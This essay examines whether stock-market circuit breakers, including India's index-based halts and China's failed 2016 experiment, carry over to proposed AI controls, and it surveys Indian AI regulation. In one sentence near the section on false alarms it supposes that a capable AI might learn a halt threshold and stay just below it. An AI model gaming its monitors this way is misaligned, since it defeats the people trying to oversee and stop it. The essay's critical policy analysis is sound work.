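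## Do stock-market circuit breakers carry over to AI?

Sanyal uses the stock market as his main evidence that people can control something they cannot predict. He and his colleagues write that its regulators' methods have "proven effective for market oversight across decades of turmoil". That description is generous, because the period includes the crash of 2008.

### The market's tools and their AI counterparts

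Sanyal and his co-authors match several market rules with their proposed AI controls. Their model for stopping an AI system is the circuit breaker, which automatically halts trading when a market index moves past a set threshold. Margin requirements and exposure limits restrict what traders may do, much as guardrails would restrict AI. Insolvency law provides what they call "ultimate overrides", because it can close a company that is no longer viable. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Sanyal added a counterpart to partitions in Delhi in February 2026, citing rules that stop one company from being both a bank and an ordinary business, and the "Chinese walls" that separate parts of a financial firm.

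Margin requirements show both the appeal of the comparison and a problem with it. A margin is the money a trader must put up to back a position. At a margin of 20%, a trader with ₹100,000 can hold a position worth ₹500,000; at 25%, the limit falls to ₹400,000. The rule limits the possible damage without anyone having to predict whether the price will rise or fall. But market regulators still have to estimate how far the price might move, which they do from long records of past trading, and riskier shares normally carry higher margins. The closest equivalent for AI would be compulsory insurance that costs more for more dangerous systems, but the paper's five principles don't include it.

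Insolvency is the weakest match. A company becomes insolvent when it can't pay its debts, which has little to do with how dangerous its products are. A profitable company with a dangerous AI model would stay in business. If the company did fail, its creditors could sell the model to someone who kept running it.

### How India's circuit breaker works

After the American stock-market crash of 1987, a commission appointed by President Reagan recommended coordinated trading halts, or circuit breakers, and the New York Stock Exchange adopted them in 1988, according to NISM's *Circuit Breaker in Share Market*. India followed in 2001 with SEBI's circular to stock exchanges, *Index based market wide circuit breaker in compulsory rolling settlement*.

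The Indian rule uses two indices of large companies, the Sensex and the Nifty 50. If either moves 10%, 15% or 20% from the previous day's close, up or down, trading in shares and share derivatives stops across the country. BSE's *Market Wide Circuit Breakers*, a page from the exchange that runs the Sensex, gives these halt times:

| Index move | When it happens | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Before 1 pm | 45 minutes |
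| 10% | 1 pm to 2.30 pm | 15 minutes |
| 10% | 2.30 pm or later | No halt |
| 15% | Before 1 pm | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 15% | 1 pm to 2 pm | 45 minutes |
| 15% | 2 pm or later | Rest of the day |
| 20% | Any time | Rest of the day |

After a temporary halt, the exchanges spend 15 minutes collecting orders and setting an opening price before normal trading resumes. Everyone knows the thresholds in advance. In an example from NSE's *Circuit Breakers*, the Nifty closed at 25,041.10 on 10 September 2024, so a fall of 2,504.10 points to 22,537 the next day would have triggered the first halt.

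On 13 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the Nifty and the Sensex both fell more than 10% within minutes of the opening. Trading stopped for 45 minutes, and the market ended the day higher, according to the stockbroker Upstox's *How Circuit Breakers on Nifty and Sensex Work*. The episode is a good example for Sanyal because the officials who wrote the rule in 2001 didn't need to foresee a pandemic. But it doesn't show that the halt caused the recovery. Ten days later, trading stopped again after a 10% fall, and the Sensex finished the day about 13% down.

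### A circuit breaker is not a manual override

Sanyal and his co-authors are inconsistent about which of their controls a circuit breaker resembles. In the text they call circuit breakers "control chokepoints", but in the closing figure they group circuit breakers with manual overrides, and put choke points with guardrails and partitions. Sanyal's later remarks don't settle the question. Business Today listed "manual override circuit breakers" among the tools he proposed in 2025, and Outlook Business reports that he compared manual overrides to the circuit breakers in financial markets.

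When nobody is paying attention, an action that needs authorisation does not go ahead, but a failure continues if the only safeguard is a manual override. A stock-market circuit breaker works whether or not anyone is watching. If the Nifty falls 10% at 11 am, trading halts without an official having to decide whether the fall is justified, because officials set the threshold years earlier.

Stock-market circuit breakers are therefore a precedent for automatic stops, like the relays that cut off parts of a power grid, but they provide little evidence about whether manual overrides work. Since people often approve bad actions and sometimes have only seconds to react, automatic stops may be better than manual overrides. The paper mentions automatic stops only briefly, when it suggests building prohibitions on extreme outcomes into an algorithm.

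### What number would stop an AI system?

An automatic stop needs something to measure, and a share index is unusually suitable. It is public, changes from moment to moment, is hard for a single company to fake, and combines prices in one currency. AI as a whole has no similar measure. A missed cancer and a wrongly refused loan have no common unit, and either may go unnoticed for months. A regulator could count reported incidents, but the count would arrive late and companies would have a reason to report fewer.

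Individual systems are easier to measure. A circuit breaker could disconnect an AI system that balances a power grid if the grid's frequency left a set range, or stop one that trades shares after a set loss. A bank could mix test applications with known answers into those its loan model reviews, and halt the model if it got too many wrong. Such measures suit bounded tasks whose failures show up quickly. They are much less useful for a general-purpose assistant that gives slightly bad medical advice, because every measurement its operator monitors might look normal.

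Stopping is also safer in a market. During a trading halt, investors still own the same shares, and most of them can wait 45 minutes. When a hospital's AI stops, patients still need care. If the system sorts emergency patients, nurses have to take over at once. If it controls a drug pump, the pump should probably continue at the last rate a doctor approved, whereas a note-taking system can simply switch off. As with a power grid, the hospital has to choose these fallbacks beforehand and practise them. It also needs a rule for restarting. Exchanges use their 15-minute session for this, but Sanyal and his co-authors don't say who would decide when a halted AI system was safe to use again.

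False alarms could easily outnumber justified halts. Suppose an AI system develops a dangerous fault on one day in 1,000, and a monitor catches 99% of these faults but also halts the system on 1% of normal days. Over 1,000 days, there would be an average of 0.99 justified halts and 9.99 false alarms, so about 91% of the halts would be unnecessary. If every halt causes the same loss, the monitor is worth having only if a justified halt prevents a loss at least 11 times as large. That may well be true of an AI system that runs a power grid, but it is unlikely for one that runs a shop's help desk.

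A false alarm in a stock market mostly delays trades, and investors share that delay. If an AI system in a hospital were halted unnecessarily, much of the harm would fall on patients, who have no say over the threshold. The paper's liability rules cover malfunctions and unintended outcomes, but not unnecessary halts. If operators had to bear the losses from such halts, they would prefer thresholds that were hard to reach, and if the regulator had to compensate them, it might hesitate to order a halt.

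Sanyal and his co-authors concede that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further, has "no parallel in capital markets", but they don't adjust their controls for it. A threshold that suits the version engineers tested may be wrong for the version running a month later, and a capable enough system might learn where the threshold is and stay just below it. Traders also adjust to thresholds, as they did in China in 2016.

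### China's four-day experiment

China introduced market-wide circuit breakers on 1 January 2016, after its CSI 300 share index fell 45% in three months. A 5% move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day.

The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day. According to Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, the first halt began at 1.12 pm and the market closed for the day at 1.33 pm, less than seven minutes after trading had resumed; on 7 January the two halts came at 9.42 am and 9.58 am. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day. Its spokesman said the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the slump, but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after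 stock rout* (2016).

Analysts told Fortune that China's thresholds were too low and too close together. After a 5% fall, a further drop of only 2.1% (2/95) closed the market for the day. In India, the index has to fall another 5.6% (5/90) after the first halt to reach even the second threshold.

Economists call the possible harm a magnet effect, because prices seem to be drawn towards the threshold. Jian and colleagues trace the idea to a model that Subrahmanyam published in 1994. An investor who needs to sell 1,000 shares would normally sell them in small lots during the day, to avoid pushing down the price. If the index is down 4.5% and trading stops at 5%, she may sell them all at once while she still can. When enough investors do the same, their selling triggers the halt.

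Jian and colleagues tested this with second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures, which are contracts on the future level of a share index. As the index fell towards a threshold, sudden price jumps became significantly more likely, especially downward ones. Prices did not become more likely to fall from one moment to the next, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. More investors wanted to trade immediately, but the supply of orders for them to trade against did not change significantly. In a comparison period without circuit breakers, the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt, but its distance from the would-be threshold had no significant effect on jumps. This is fairly good evidence that the rule changed how investors behaved, although trading was halted on only two days.

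Other research is divided. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Kim, Suardi and Zhao conclude that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed the process by which trading reveals what shares are worth. At least one other study of the Chinese rule finds no magnet effect. Earlier results are also mixed, as Jian and colleagues point out, and most concern limits on single shares, because market-wide halts are rare.

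The Chinese case suggests that a circuit breaker with badly chosen thresholds can be worse than none. To choose them well, a regulator needs to know how much the index moves on an ordinary bad day. Stock exchanges have decades of price data, and Chinese regulators still chose badly. An AI regulator would have much less data, especially for a new system.

Something like the magnet effect could happen with AI. If hospitals expected the regulator to shut down a diagnostic system, they might rush their remaining scans through it, or all switch to a rival system and overload it. They would have less reason to hurry if the regulator halted only the failing system and a tested backup was ready.

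### What Indian financial regulators have taken up

SEBI is closest to adopting controls like Sanyal's, though only for financial markets. Its June 2025 consultation paper proposed that firms test AI models separately from live trading and provide for human intervention. In October 2026 its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said that SEBI was finalising guidelines that would include kill switches and human oversight, according to Business Standard's *Sebi reviews short selling, SLB rules; plans AI sandbox, bond market-making* (2026). Prokerala's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026) reports that by mid-November he was promising the guidelines "soon", with people supervising critical decisions.

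The resemblance doesn't show that Sanyal influenced SEBI. Business Standard links the guidelines to a toolkit from the International Organization of Securities Commissions, and kill switches were already familiar in algorithmic trading. SEBI's guidelines will also be tiered, which is hard to reconcile with Sanyal's objection to sorting AI by risk. Dewan's *AI Roulette*, a column for the legal news site Bar and Bench, supports the tiers as a way to contain AI's opaque and potentially catastrophic risks. Experts in Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) warn that small investors could lose money through faulty algorithms, biased recommendations or too little human oversight.

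The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, puts more emphasis on leniency. One of its officials, Murlidhar Manchala, told the Delhi panel that AI is probabilistic and can fail even at a well-run firm. He said the report setting out the bank's AI framework had therefore suggested leniency for a first lapse if the firm had guardrails and incident reporting in place and investigated the cause. He seems to have listed manual overrides too, but the transcript is garbled there.

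Sanyal told the same panel that somebody should know in advance that they will be punished when an AI system fails. The two positions are compatible if the firm still has to compensate its customers. But a regulator that punishes every failure will probably hear about fewer of them, and it depends heavily on hearing about them if it doesn't try to predict them.

Sanyal and his co-authors also recommend regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision. India's financial regulators already run them. Praveen Kamat, an official at GIFT City, a financial zone in Gujarat, described an approach close to Sanyal's. He said the aim was to cap the risks the regulator could identify without going into a system's internal mechanics, then write rules based on the results. A firm can already run one test across four financial regulators, but Kamat said the law makes this difficult.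 For instance, GIFT City doesn't permit transactions in rupees, the norm elsewhere in India. Sandboxes also test only a few systems at a time, so regulators can't learn much from them about the failures Sanyal fears most, which come from large numbers of connected systems.

Kamat also described a precedent that is closer to AI than circuit breakers are. He was working in SEBI's surveillance department in 2008 when staff noticed 1,000 orders arriving within a couple of microseconds. They found that one firm had started using trading algorithms in 2004 and that others had followed. SEBI issued guidelines in 2010, once the volume was large, and algorithmic trading kept growing. Kamat considers this a success. But SEBI could safely wait six years because the early volumes were small, and Sanyal argues that a seemingly harmless AI system might cause a disaster before anyone has written the rules.

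### Towards a national law

India's IT ministry published its national AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, relying on existing laws and voluntary measures. The guidelines also called for an India-specific framework for assessing risk, which on that point put the ministry closer to Europe's approach than to Sanyal's.

The government moved towards binding rules in 2026. In April a newly formed government group on AI was preparing to push for a single legal framework for AI companies (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). On 8 October Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised a consultation paper within a month as the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026). Indian officials use that term for rules that technology itself helps to enforce, a description that would fit partitions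 and automatic stops. On 23 October Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law, only months after the government had said it didn't need one covering all sectors (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

Others propose different models. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, urges India to borrow the EU's risk-based design while learning from Europe's mistakes. Sunil Mittal, chairman of the telecoms company Bharti Airtel, said it would be "foolish" to wait for an accident and wanted a global framework like aviation's (Rediff, *Bharti Airtel Chairman Calls For Urgent AI Regulation Before Accidents Occur*, 2026). Aviation regulators certify an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, so his model, like the EU's, relies on the advance assessment that Sanyal distrusts.

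The ministry missed its deadline for the consultation paper. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the paper was still not out, so SEBI's guidelines may well come first.
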